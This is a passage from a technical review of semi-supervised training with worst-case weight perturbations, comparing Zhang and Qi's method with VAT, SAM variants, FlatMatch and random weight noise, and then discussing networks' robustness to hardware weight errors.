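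The full method's error also differs between the main comparison (9.72%) and the ablation (9.51%), although both use the same dataset and number of labels. Zhang and Qi do not explain the 0.21-point difference, which is more than two-thirds of the gain from DropConnect. The two figures might come from different numbers of runs or different choices of labelled images.

Even if the gain from combining the two is real, it could come from a stronger penalty rather than from cutting connections. The second perturbation usually increases the output change, and a slightly longer noise vector might have had the same effect. Zhang and Qi do not report the error for other noise lengths, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

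### How many connections to cut, and where

Zhang and Qi also varied the drop ratio, with additive noise and entropy minimisation switched on throughout.

| Drop ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 9.81 | 9.51 | 9.66 | 9.78 | 9.92 | 10.26 |

From a drop ratio of 0.2 upwards, the error rises at every step. Five unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order less than 1% of the time, so large drop ratios very probably do some harm. The steady rise also suggests that these figures vary less than the standard deviation of 0.31 implies, perhaps because every network used the same labelled images. This makes the gain from DropConnect a little more believable.

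The results don't include a drop ratio of zero, which would show the error of additive noise with entropy minimisation but without DropConnect. If entropy minimisation removes 0.34 points without DropConnect, as it does with it, that error would be roughly 10.15 − 0.34 = 9.81%, the same as at a drop ratio of 0.1. On that assumption, only ratios of 0.2 and 0.3 lower the error by more than a few hundredths of a point, and ratios of 0.5 and above raise it. At 0.7 the error is 10.26%, which is higher than the 10.15% for additive noise alone.

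The choice of layers matters about as much. Cutting connections in the first layer of each block gives an error of 9.77%, compared with 9.51% for the second layer and 10.08% for the third. Against the same guessed baseline of 9.81%, cutting connections in the first layers barely lowers the error, and cutting them in the third layers raises it.

This comparison always drops a fifth of the connections, but the number dropped depends on the layer's size. Going by the usual layer sizes for this network, it is about 296,000 in the first layers, 174,000 in the second and 154,000 in the third. The third layers do worst even though they lose the fewest connections. One of them produces the 128 features from which the network computes its answer, and cutting the fifth of its connections whose loss does the most harm may damage the predictions too much to be useful in training. Zhang and Qi do not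 report how much each choice changes the output, which would test this explanation.

It is also unclear how reliable their choice of a 0.2 drop ratio was. They write that they chose their settings on a validation set with "20% labeled examples from the training set". If this means a fifth of the 4,000 labelled images, the validation set had 800 images. Error measured on 800 images has a standard error of about 1 point, while all the drop ratios in the table lie within 0.75 points of each other. Comparing settings on the same images reduces this uncertainty, but probably not enough to identify 0.2 as the best ratio reliably. If it means a fifth of all 50,000 training images, the choice was more reliable but used 10,000 labels, more than twice as many as training did.

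### If the noise also reached the images

It is unclear whether Zhang and Qi's additive noise changed the weights, the images or both, and this affects the comparison with VAT. If the noise changed only the weights, the drop in error from 11.36% to 10.15% would suggest that perturbing weights works better than perturbing images. If it changed only the images, the two methods are much the same, and the longer training could explain the improvement. If it changed both, the result for additive noise already comes from combining input and weight perturbations.

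Other researchers have found such combinations very effective. Cicek and Soatto wrote down the same additive penalty on weights a year before Zhang and Qi, but their algorithm is simpler. On each minibatch, it moves a random half of the weights a tiny step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the other half in the direction that lowers it. Splitting the weights is essential because a step up followed by a step down along nearly the same gradient would only change the effective learning rate. On unlabelled images, the loss is the entropy of the predictions, so the algorithm never measures the output change.

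Their four combinations gave these error rates, averaged over three random choices of labelled images:

| With entropy minimisation | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.29 | 5.68 |
| Weight perturbation | 11.96 | 4.52 |
| VAT | 11.63 | 4.01 |
| Both | 9.28 | 3.53 |

Disturbing both the weights and the images lowers the error on CIFAR-10 by 6.01 points, which is 86% of the sum of the two methods' separate gains. On SVHN the share is 76%. The two methods evidently have partly different effects. Some of the gain may come from extra updates to the network, since the weight algorithm takes several steps on each minibatch.

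Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with adversarial dropout, which switches off hidden units. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 11.96% with their own version of VAT, 11.32% with adversarial dropout, and 9.22% with the two penalties added together. The improvement of 2.1 points over adversarial dropout alone is seven times what Zhang and Qi gained from adding DropConnect. The improvement on SVHN was much smaller, from 3.74% to 3.55%.

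If Zhang and Qi's noise acted on the weights, as DropConnect does, the two perturbations may overlap, which could explain why their gain was small. If the noise acted on the images, DropConnect added much less to a method that perturbs the inputs than we would expect from the other two papers.

### Was it the best result on this network?

Zhang and Qi's method does better than every other method in their tables on both datasets. They conclude that it beats the state of the art, but the tables leave out adversarial dropout combined with VAT, which appeared at a conference in early 2018, and Cicek and Soatto's method from 2019.

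| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial dropout with VAT | 9.22 ± 0.10 | 3.55 ± 0.07 | 5 |
| Cicek and Soatto, with VAT | 9.28 ± 0.21 | 3.53 ± 0.24 | 3 |
| Zhang and Qi | 9.72 ± 0.31 | 3.58 ± 0.19 | 10 |

All three use the same type of network and similar changes to the training images. Their errors on SVHN are indistinguishable. On CIFAR-10, the error of Zhang and Qi's method is about half a percentage point higher, and it is still higher if we use the 9.51% from the ablation. So the method did not have the lowest published error on this network with these numbers of labels. It may have had the lowest with fewer labels, but neither of the other papers gives results for that case.

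I would not read much into the order of the three, and neither should anyone choosing between them.

The choice of divergence alone can change the error by more than the difference between the variants. When Park and colleagues combined adversarial dropout with VAT on CIFAR-10, the error was 9.22% when they measured adversarial dropout's output change with the squared difference, and 10.07% with the KL divergence, which Zhang and Qi use. Tarvainen and Valpola also got better results from the squared difference with Mean Teacher.

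### Few-label learning since then

Comparing training methods on a single network is sensible, but it doesn't show how much the network itself affects error. In 2017, Tarvainen and Valpola replaced the 13-layer network with a 26-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers. Mean Teacher's error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels fell from 12.31% to 6.28%, which is 3.4 points lower than the error Zhang and Qi reported three years later.

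The larger change was in how methods alter the images. Chen and colleagues group Zhang and Qi's method with others that disturb the model, such as pseudo-ensembles and adversarial dropout. They put FixMatch, also from 2020, in a separate group that relies on strong automatic image changes, such as distorting the colours or blanking out part of the picture. FixMatch trains the network to give a strongly altered image the same label that it confidently gives a mildly altered version. Its error on CIFAR-10 is about 5% with 250 labels, and by 2021 refined versions had reached about the same error with 40 labels, or four per class. These results come from a residual network with roughly half as many weights as the 13-layer one.

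Zhang and Qi's method is therefore of historical interest as a way of classifying small photographs from a few labels. But Jiang and colleagues also use the worst-case idea in the newer setting, by placing a penalty on the most inconsistent altered version of each image. Zhang and Qi use only mirrored and slightly shifted images, so their results don't show whether worst-case weight changes would still help alongside strong image changes.

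### An experiment that would rank the variants

A fair test would start with four versions of the same training procedure: no penalty, additive noise alone, DropConnect alone, and both. Entropy minimisation would be on in all four or off in all four. The noise would act only on the weights, and VAT would be a separate fifth version, to distinguish the effect of altering images from the effect of altering weights. All versions would use the same optimiser, number of updates and image changes, and get the same amount of tuning on a small validation set.

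The harder part is to make the perturbations equally strong. A noise length of 0.1 and a drop ratio of 0.2 have no common unit, but we can compare how much each changes the network's output. The experimenters could train one network without a penalty and measure the average divergence that each perturbation causes in it. Suppose noise of length 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a drop ratio of 0.2 gives 0.08. For small noise, the divergence grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length to 0.2 would also give 0.08. In the combined version, both perturbations would have to be weaker so that together they give 0.08. Otherwise, the combination might lower error more simply because it perturbs the network more strongly.

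Matching the variants at a single strength could still favour one of them, since the best output change for additive noise may not be the best for DropConnect. Repeating the comparison at several strengths would show whether one variant is better throughout the range or only in part of it. Recording the output change during training would also help, because each penalty reduces the divergence it measures, so the variants may not stay matched.

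Finally, if results vary with a standard deviation of 0.31 points, the test needs about 17 runs of each variant to detect a true difference of 0.30 points four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer runs would be enough if every variant used the same sets of labelled images and the same starting weights, because much of the variation would then cancel. Even with 17 runs each, the four main variants at one strength would take 68 training runs of a network with 3.1 million weights, which is a small amount of computation today.

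## Does the worst direction do more than random noise?

Finding the worst weight change takes extra computation at every training step, while generating random noise takes almost none. For images, training with noise in the worst direction clearly lowers error more than training with noise in a random direction. For weights, the worst direction works better than random noise of the same length, but much longer random noise can be just as good. Most of the evidence about weights comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against the weight change that raises the labelled loss most.

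### SAM and the output-change penalty

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). It replaces the labelled loss $L(\theta)$ with the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$L^{\mathrm{SAM}}(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta),\qquad \delta\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

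A training step computes the gradient on a minibatch, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along it to raise the loss, and computes a second gradient there. It then restores the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. The motivation is an older idea that a network generalises better if its weights lie in a flat region, where small changes hardly raise the loss.

SAM needs labels, unlike the output-change penalty, but it can follow the gradient of the labelled loss, which is usually nonzero, instead of starting from a random direction and using power iteration. Zhang and Qi also keep the loss at the undisturbed weights as a separate term, whereas SAM does not.

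The two methods respond to different properties of the loss. To second order, with $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the labelled loss, SAM minimises

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the middle term dominates for most of training, so SAM mainly penalises steep slopes. But flatness depends on the curvature in the last term, which matters only once the gradient is small. In their experiment, switching from plain training to SAM at epoch 160 of 200 gave nearly the same accuracy as using SAM throughout. The output-change penalty has no middle term at any stage.

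### When the two nearly agree

For cross-entropy, the curvature of the labelled loss is

$$H=S+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2z_k\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the sensitivity matrix for the KL divergence, computed on the labelled examples, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $z_k$ is the score for class $k$. The second term shrinks as the predictions approach the labels. But $S$ also shrinks as the network becomes more certain, so the two matrices are close in relative terms only if the scores also respond almost linearly to small weight changes.

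In that case, the two searches are also closely related. Near a minimum $\theta^*$ of the labelled loss, the gradient is about $H(\theta-\theta^*)$, so SAM's direction is one step of power iteration starting from the displacement $\theta-\theta^*$. The output-change penalty starts its step from a random direction instead. Both steps favour the directions of highest curvature.

The sigmoid unit with four points at $(\pm2,\pm1)$ and weights (1, 0) shows the limits of this agreement. If the two points on the right are labelled "one" and the two on the left "zero", SAM moves the weights in the direction (−1, 0). The worst noise for the output-change penalty lies along the same axis but can point either way. In this unit $H$ equals $S$ exactly, because the score is linear in the weights. But with $\rho=0.1$, the slope raises the loss by 0.024 and the curvature by only 0.002, so SAM's objective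 still differs a lot from the penalty.

Adaptive SAM, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in *ASAM* (2021), avoids SAM's dependence on the scale of each layer. If $T$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values and $g$ is the gradient, the noise is

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{T^2g}{\|Tg\|}$$

If a weight of 2 and a weight of 0.1 have equal gradients, SAM changes both by the same amount, while adaptive SAM changes the larger one 400 times as much as the smaller.

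### Random and worst-case noise on images

Miyato and colleagues compared worst-direction and random noise in their work on VAT. Their random version penalises the change in output caused by a random change to the input, and skips the power iteration. The table gives error rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Data | Labels | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
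|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30 | 5.81 |

Worst-case noise gives lower error than random noise in every row, and the gap is largest when labels are scarce. Random noise also helps somewhat. With all the CIFAR-10 labels, error without either penalty was 6.67%.

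Random noise also makes the training gradient more erratic, which alone could explain the gap. To test this on MNIST, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random draws at each update and tuned the weight of the penalty. Random noise still gave higher error than the worst-case direction, so they concluded that using the worst direction matters in itself. For small noise, the worst-case penalty is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix for each image, while the random-noise penalty is proportional to the sum of all the eigenvalues.

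These results may not hold for weights. An image has a few thousand values and becomes unrecognisable if the noise is too long, but a network has millions of weights, and a long random change to them may do little damage.

### A random direction of the same length

In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) replaced the direction of SAM's weight change with a random one and kept the length of the change at 0.09. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs, without shifting or mirroring the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last 50 epochs and three runs.

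| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.0002 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| SAM with a random direction | 0.0002 | 99.0 | 76.5 |
| Plain training | 0.0002 | 99.0 | 76.7 |
| Plain training | 0 | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| Tuned random noise | 0 | 95.7 | 80.1 |
| Tuned random noise | 0.0002 | 88.3 | 81.6 |

SAM is no better than plain training when it uses a random direction, so a weight change of length 0.09 does not help in every direction. This is expected because ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which gives a random direction a typical cosine of only 1/3,300 with the gradient. Moving the weights by 0.09 in a random direction therefore barely changes the network.

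The last two rows are more informative. Han and colleagues also added independent noise to every weight and chose its strength by trying 60 settings. In the first of these rows, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.075 per weight and a total length of about 250, roughly 2,800 times the length of SAM's change. Validation accuracy is within 0.4 points of SAM's. In the second, with the same weight decay as SAM and slightly weaker noise, accuracy is 1.1 points higher than SAM's.

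Random noise seems to reach this accuracy in a different way. SAM fits nearly every training image, while the network with the best random noise gets 12% of them wrong. Weight decay may strengthen the noise by keeping the weights small, which makes the same noise larger relative to them. Han and colleagues also tried noise with the same averages and spreads as SAM's own weight changes. Training with this noise alone gave at most 78.6% accuracy, so these statistics do not account for SAM's advantage.

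The comparison somewhat favours random noise, because all the SAM runs use the same radius. Accuracy is also low by current standards, because the network is trained without data augmentation. With standard augmentation, ResNet-18 reaches about 96% on CIFAR-10, and random noise may help less in that setting.

### Longer random noise on larger problems

Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, tested random noise with the usual image changes. On a trained ResNet-18, random noise had to be roughly 100 times as long as SAM's change to raise the training loss by the same amount. They scale the noise to the size of each convolutional filter. At the strength they use for CIFAR, the noise on one of the network's largest filters (4,608 weights) is about two-thirds as long as the filter.

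Noise this large makes it hard for training to settle. Their bound on the average squared gradient contains a term proportional to the noise variance times the number of weights, and further training does not reduce it. They therefore average the loss under noise with the loss at the undisturbed weights:

$$L^{\mathrm{mixed}}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta+\delta)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta)$$

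$\lambda$ is one half in most experiments. An adaptive version also puts less noise on filters that have recently had large gradients. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. WideResNet-28-10 is a larger residual network than ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Computation |
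|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.10 | 82.51 | 76.62 | 1× |
| Random noise | 80.21 | 83.67 | 76.77 | 1× |
| Adaptive random noise | 80.71 | 83.96 | 77.02 | 1× |
| SAM | 80.48 | 84.68 | 77.15 | 2× |
| Mixed | 81.18 | 84.37 | 77.82 | 2× |
| Mixed and adaptive | 81.38 | 84.62 | 78.04 | 2× |

Training with simple random noise gives lower accuracy than SAM in all three columns, but it needs half the computation. With the same computation as SAM, the mixed, adaptive version of random noise is about 0.9 points more accurate in two columns and nearly equal in the third.

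The mixed method and SAM differ in more than direction, so this result does not show that random directions are better than worst-case ones. The mixed method includes the loss at the undisturbed weights, which SAM lacks. It also uses a different minibatch for each half of the objective, and so uses twice as many images per update. This second difference had little effect on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where accuracy was 81.14% with the same minibatch for both halves and 81.38% with different ones. It might matter more on ImageNet, where training usually stops before the network fits the data well.

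The two approaches are also mathematically related. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on training for large weight changes, cites Möllenhoff and Khan (2023), who derive SAM as a relaxation of the average loss under random noise. Li and colleagues point out that real networks don't meet the conditions for an exact equivalence, so the result doesn't predict which method will be more accurate.

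### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

For small additive noise, the output-change penalty is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of $S$. Han and colleagues tested something similar by adding curvature penalties to the labelled loss, computed only for the weights $W$ of the last layer. One version uses the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, and another uses the largest eigenvalue:

$$R_{\mathrm{trace}}=\|W\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_W),\qquad R_{\mathrm{top}}=\|W\|^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H_W)$$

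The largest-eigenvalue penalty did best, with a validation accuracy of 78.6%. That is half a point above plain training without weight decay and 1.9 points below SAM.

The penalty in this experiment is similar to the output-change penalty. Scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so the term with the labels drops out of $H_W$, leaving only the last layer's part of $S$. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty on the largest eigenvalue matches an output-change penalty with noise about 1.4% as long as the last layer's weight vector.

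The result therefore suggests that a weak penalty of this kind cannot reproduce SAM's benefit when applied only to the last layer. It is weak evidence about noise in every layer, because the last layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. Han and colleagues also did not tune the coefficients thoroughly, and they used labels for every image, whereas the output-change penalty is meant mainly for data with few labels.

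Eigen-SAM (Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about the whole network, because it aligns SAM's weight change with the top eigenvector of $H$. Wang and colleagues compared Eigen-SAM with other versions of SAM, including their own LE-SAM, which changes the radius during training.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.31 | 81.55 | 76.02 |
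| SAM | 80.17 | 83.42 | 76.70 |
| Adaptive SAM | 80.68 | 83.63 | 76.68 |
| Eigen-SAM | 80.52 | 83.54 | 76.94 |
| Friendly SAM | 80.73 | 83.81 | 76.93 |
| LE-SAM | 81.51 | 84.91 | 77.41 |

Eigen-SAM is 0.1 to 0.4 points more accurate than SAM, so a direction of high curvature works at least as well as the gradient. But SAM already achieves most of the gain over plain training, and a more careful search for the worst direction adds little.

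Friendly SAM, which deliberately avoids the direction that is worst for the data as a whole, does slightly better still. It subtracts a running average of past gradients from the current one, which leaves the part specific to the current minibatch. When Li and colleagues chose SAM's direction on one minibatch and computed the update on another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, about the same as plain training. SAM's benefit seems to depend on worsening the predictions for the same images used to compute the update.

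### Using labels to choose the direction: FlatMatch

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *FlatMatch*, combine SAM's search with a penalty on the output change. They move the weights in the direction that raises the labelled loss most, and then penalise how far this changes the predictions on unlabelled images:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|},\qquad R=\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{unlabelled}}\big[\ell\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(x),f_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

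As in SAM, the search needs no random start or power iteration. Huang and colleagues had noticed that, in ordinary semi-supervised training, the loss on the few labelled images was low but rose sharply when the weights changed, while the loss on unlabelled images was higher and flatter. FlatMatch is meant to carry information from the labelled images to the unlabelled ones.

The table compares its error rates with those of FixMatch and of FreeMatch, a later method that adjusts how confident a prediction must be before training uses it as a label.

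| Data and labels | FixMatch | FreeMatch | FlatMatch | Cheaper FlatMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47 | 4.90 | 5.58 | 5.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 4.86 | 4.88 | 4.22 | 4.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21 | 4.10 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42 | 37.98 | 38.76 | 38.98 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 28.03 | 26.47 | 25.38 | 25.62 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20 | 21.68 | 19.01 | 19.78 |

FlatMatch clearly leads on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels. Its leads on CIFAR-10 are less certain, because its results there vary much more between runs than FreeMatch's. With 250 labels, its lead is 0.66 points and its standard deviation is 1.14.

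FlatMatch does worse than FreeMatch when there are very few labels. On CIFAR-10 with ten labels, its error is 15.2%, compared with 8.1% for FreeMatch. The gradient from so few labeled images varies widely and can point more than 90 degrees away from the gradient of the full objective. Huang and colleagues largely solved this by first training with an ordinary method for 16 epochs, then using the network's most confident predictions as extra labels when choosing the direction of the weight change. With 500 images labeled this way, the ten-label error fell to 7.4%.

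FlatMatch-e needs less computation than FlatMatch because it takes the direction from a running average of earlier gradients on labelled data, which avoids a separate backward pass. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, its error was 25.6% with the average and 29.4% with only the previous minibatch's gradient.

Huang and colleagues also varied which images set the direction and which ones the penalty covered. In the same setting, the error was 26.9% with labelled images for both and 36.3% with unlabelled images for both. They attribute the higher error to noisy gradients on unlabelled data. This suggests that directions found without true labels may be less reliable, but it does not directly test Zhang and Qi's search, which does not try to raise a loss. Huang and colleagues also did not try random noise of a tuned length, so their results do not establish that FlatMatch needs the worst direction.

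### How far to move the weights

A poor choice of radius can cancel the benefit of a good direction. In FlatMatch, increasing $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.25 raised the CIFAR-100 error by 0.05 points with 400 labels, 1.2 points with 2,500 and 3.4 points with 10,000.

LE-SAM avoids a fixed radius by choosing how much the loss should rise. If the target is $\sigma$, the radius is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\sigma}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

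With a target $\sigma$ of 0.35, the weights move 0.1 when the gradient has length 3.5 and 0.35 when it has length 1. A cap can stop the radius from growing too large when the gradient is close to zero. When the cap doesn't apply, the rise estimated from the slope is always $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is constant, it adds nothing to the training gradient, and the curvature term determines how the method differs from plain training. LE-SAM improves on SAM by 0.7 to 1.5 points in the table above, more than Eigen-SAM gains by changing the direction.

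The same idea could work for the output-change penalty. Since that penalty is about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$, a target change of $c$ requires a perturbation of length $\epsilon=\sqrt{2c/\lambda_{\max}}$. If training treats $\epsilon$ as a constant when computing each update, the gradient of the penalty is $c$ times the gradient of $\ln\lambda_{\max}$. Halving a small eigenvalue would then count as much as halving a large one.

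A suitable radius also depends on the number of weights being changed. Ueno and colleagues enlarge the radius as they prune a network, multiplying it by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$ after removing a fraction $s$ of the weights. Removing 90% of the weights makes the radius 3.2 times as large. The average change per weight, counting the change to removed weights as zero, then stays about the same as in the full network.

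### The cost of each update

Most of the extra cost comes from backward passes.

| Method | Backward passes per update |
|---|---|
| Plain training or random weight noise | 1 |
| Cheaper FlatMatch | 1 |
| SAM, adaptive SAM or LE-SAM | 2 |
| Mixed random noise | 2 |
| FlatMatch | 2 |
| Output-change penalty with random noise | 2 |
| Output-change penalty with one power iteration | 3 |

Training time also depends on whether the passes can run in parallel. SAM must finish its first pass before starting the second, so it takes about twice as long as plain training. The two passes of mixed random noise are independent, so on parallel hardware they take no longer than one. LE-SAM's changing radius adds very little time. An epoch with ResNet-18 took 9.3 seconds, compared with 9.1 for SAM.

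For the output-change penalty, finding the worst direction raises the number of backward passes from two to three. Training could therefore make about three updates with random noise in the time it takes to make two with worst-case noise. A fair test would give both versions the same total computation and tune the noise length separately for each. Neither Zhang and Qi nor the later papers on SAM report such a test. The nearest comparison is between the published errors of the Π-model, which relies on random dropout, and those of Zhang and Qi's full method. But the two also differ in their training schedules, and only Zhang and Qi's method includes entropy minimisation.

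## Do such networks hold up when their weights really change?

Training with random weight noise helps a network stay accurate when random errors later change its weights, and training with random DropConnect helps when connections break. Neither protects reliably against the most damaging weight change, especially in deeper networks. The studies below test methods related to the output-change penalty, such as SAM, random noise and adversarial training on labelled data, but not the penalty itself. Zhang and Qi did not test their trained networks with changed weights.

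### Where weights change

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a memory device. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of a grid of these devices, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. This multiplies a vector by a matrix without moving any weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100 processor for models that fit on such chips.

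However, the chip writes slightly wrong values to the devices, the values drift afterwards, and each reading is slightly different. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) distinguishes errors that happen once, such as writing errors, from errors that recur during operation, such as read noise. A writing error stays the same for every input, like the shared weight change in the output-change penalty.

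Weights can change on digital hardware too. Low-precision storage rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. If these values are 0.1 apart, rounding moves no weight within their range by more than 0.05. An attacker may also corrupt the stored weights. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues) describes attacks that alter one layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images but still gets most others right.

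| Cause | Effect on the weights | Closest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Analog memory errors | Every weight shifts slightly | Additive, in a random direction |
| Cells that read as zero | Some weights vanish | DropConnect, with a random mask |
| Low-precision storage | Every weight moves to a permitted value | Additive, with a limit on each weight |
| Deliberate corruption | An attacker chooses the changes | Worst case of either kind |

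The additive noise used in training only loosely matches hardware errors. Zhang and Qi limit the length of the whole noise vector, while hardware errors usually have a typical size or a limit for each weight. An error of 0.03 on each of ResNet-18's 11 million weights gives a vector of length about 100, roughly a thousand times the radius of 0.09 that Han and colleagues used for SAM.

### Random errors of different sizes

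*Incorruptible Neural Networks*, by Philip Jacobson and colleagues, compares SAM with random-noise training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. After training, they added random noise to the weights in proportion to the largest weight in each filter. Errors on an analog chip also grow with the largest weight, because the chip has to fit all its weights into a fixed range of conductances. Scaling up the weights therefore does not make the errors relatively smaller.

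The table shows test accuracy in per cent. "Ramped" means that the perturbation started at zero and grew during training.

| Noise in use | Plain training | Random noise | SAM | Random noise, ramped | SAM, ramped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

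Each figure is for the best of the training strengths they tried, averaged over three networks and ten draws of noise. They also stopped training at the epoch with the highest noisy test accuracy, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

SAM does best under weak noise, mainly because it is more accurate without noise. At a noise level of 0.02, the best SAM network loses 1.1 points and the best random-noise network loses 1.0, but the SAM network starts 1.6 points higher. Under strong noise, random-noise training does far better. A larger SAM radius doesn't help there. The best radius is 0.2 or 0.3 at every noise level, and a radius of 0.8 gives only 19% accuracy at the highest noise level, far below plain training.

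Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to a vanishing gradient. SAM computes its update at a point uphill from the current weights, and a large radius quickly drives training into flat regions, where small gradients shrink the updates and training stalls before it reaches a low loss. Gradients were smallest in the early epochs, when the learning rate is high and a network normally makes most of its progress. Random noise has a milder effect because the loss rises much less in a random direction.

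Ramping helps because it lets the network make progress before the perturbation becomes strong. With ramping, SAM's best final radius rises from 0.3 to 1.0. At the highest noise level, ramping adds 3.9 points for random noise and 6.6 for SAM, but at the lowest it adds only about half a point for each.

The output-change penalty might suffer less from vanishing gradients, because the loss on labelled data is still computed at the undisturbed weights and supplies a gradient there. A strong penalty could still outweigh that gradient early in training. The Π-model gradually increases its penalty coefficient during training, though for a different reason, and the noise length or drop ratio could be increased in the same way.

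Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two real kinds of memory: RRAM, which stores a weight as a resistance, and SONOS, a type of flash memory. The typical weight error was about ten times as large for RRAM as for SONOS.

| Training | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.6 | 79.3 |
| SAM, best fixed radius | 68.4 | 80.3 |
| SAM, ramped | 66.2 | 80.8 |
| Random noise, best fixed strength | 74.0 | 79.0 |
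| Random noise, ramped | 74.3 | 78.9 |

The RRAM results agree with those for strong noise, except that ramping lowered SAM's accuracy by 2.3 points. That may be chance, since the ramped networks varied by about 2.6 points. On SONOS, weight errors didn't lower the accuracy of plain training, so the other methods had no loss to prevent. SAM's lead there was just its usual advantage in accuracy, and random-noise training did slightly worse than plain training.

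### Broken connections

A memory cell can also fail completely. In *Drop-Connect as a Fault-Tolerance Approach for RRAM-based Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2024), Xiang, Xie and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with random DropConnect, then simulated cells stuck in a state that reads as zero. For each fault rate, they simulated 100 chips with different broken cells and averaged the accuracy. The method uses the expected number of faults but not their positions, so one trained network can be used on many chips. After training, an extra pass over the data with frozen weights adjusts the normalisation layers to the expected fault rate.

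With 10% of cells broken, VGG13 and MobileNet V2 lose less than 2 points of accuracy. At 30%, MobileNet V2 loses less than 1 point, while VGG13 and ResNet20 apparently lose between 6 and 20. The loss of around 79% that the paper also mentions for ResNet20 at this fault rate is probably its accuracy, because widening the networks improves accuracy by at most 12.5 points and the widened ResNet20 still loses only about 7.

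MobileNet V2's result is less impressive than it looks, because Xiang and colleagues ran its 1×1 convolutions on ordinary processors without faults. A 1×1 convolution combines the channels at a single position in the image, using one weight for each pair of input and output channels, so a single broken cell cuts the link between two channels. A 3×3 convolution has nine weights per pair, and all nine must break to cut the link. At a fault rate of 30%, a 1×1 layer loses 30% of its links and a 3×3 layer loses about one in 50,000.

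The simulated faults in MobileNet V2 excluded its 1×1 layers, which contain about 97% of the convolutional weights in the standard design, so they affected only a small part of the network. ResNet20's accuracy fell sharply when its 1×1 layers were exposed to faults, even with DropConnect in those layers during training. Replacing them with 3×3 layers solved most of the problem and gave about the same accuracy as keeping the original layers on fault-free hardware.

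Going by the layer sizes that Miyato and colleagues list, Zhang and Qi's network has two 1×1 layers, and Zhang and Qi's best setting cuts connections in one of them. These layers would be obvious places to look for weaknesses in their trained networks.

Spare capacity also helps. With 60% more channels, ResNet20 loses 0.2 points at a fault rate of 10% and about 3 at 20%. But the wider network needs about 2.5 times as much time and energy, which offsets part of the benefit of using analog memory.

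### Training for more damage than expected

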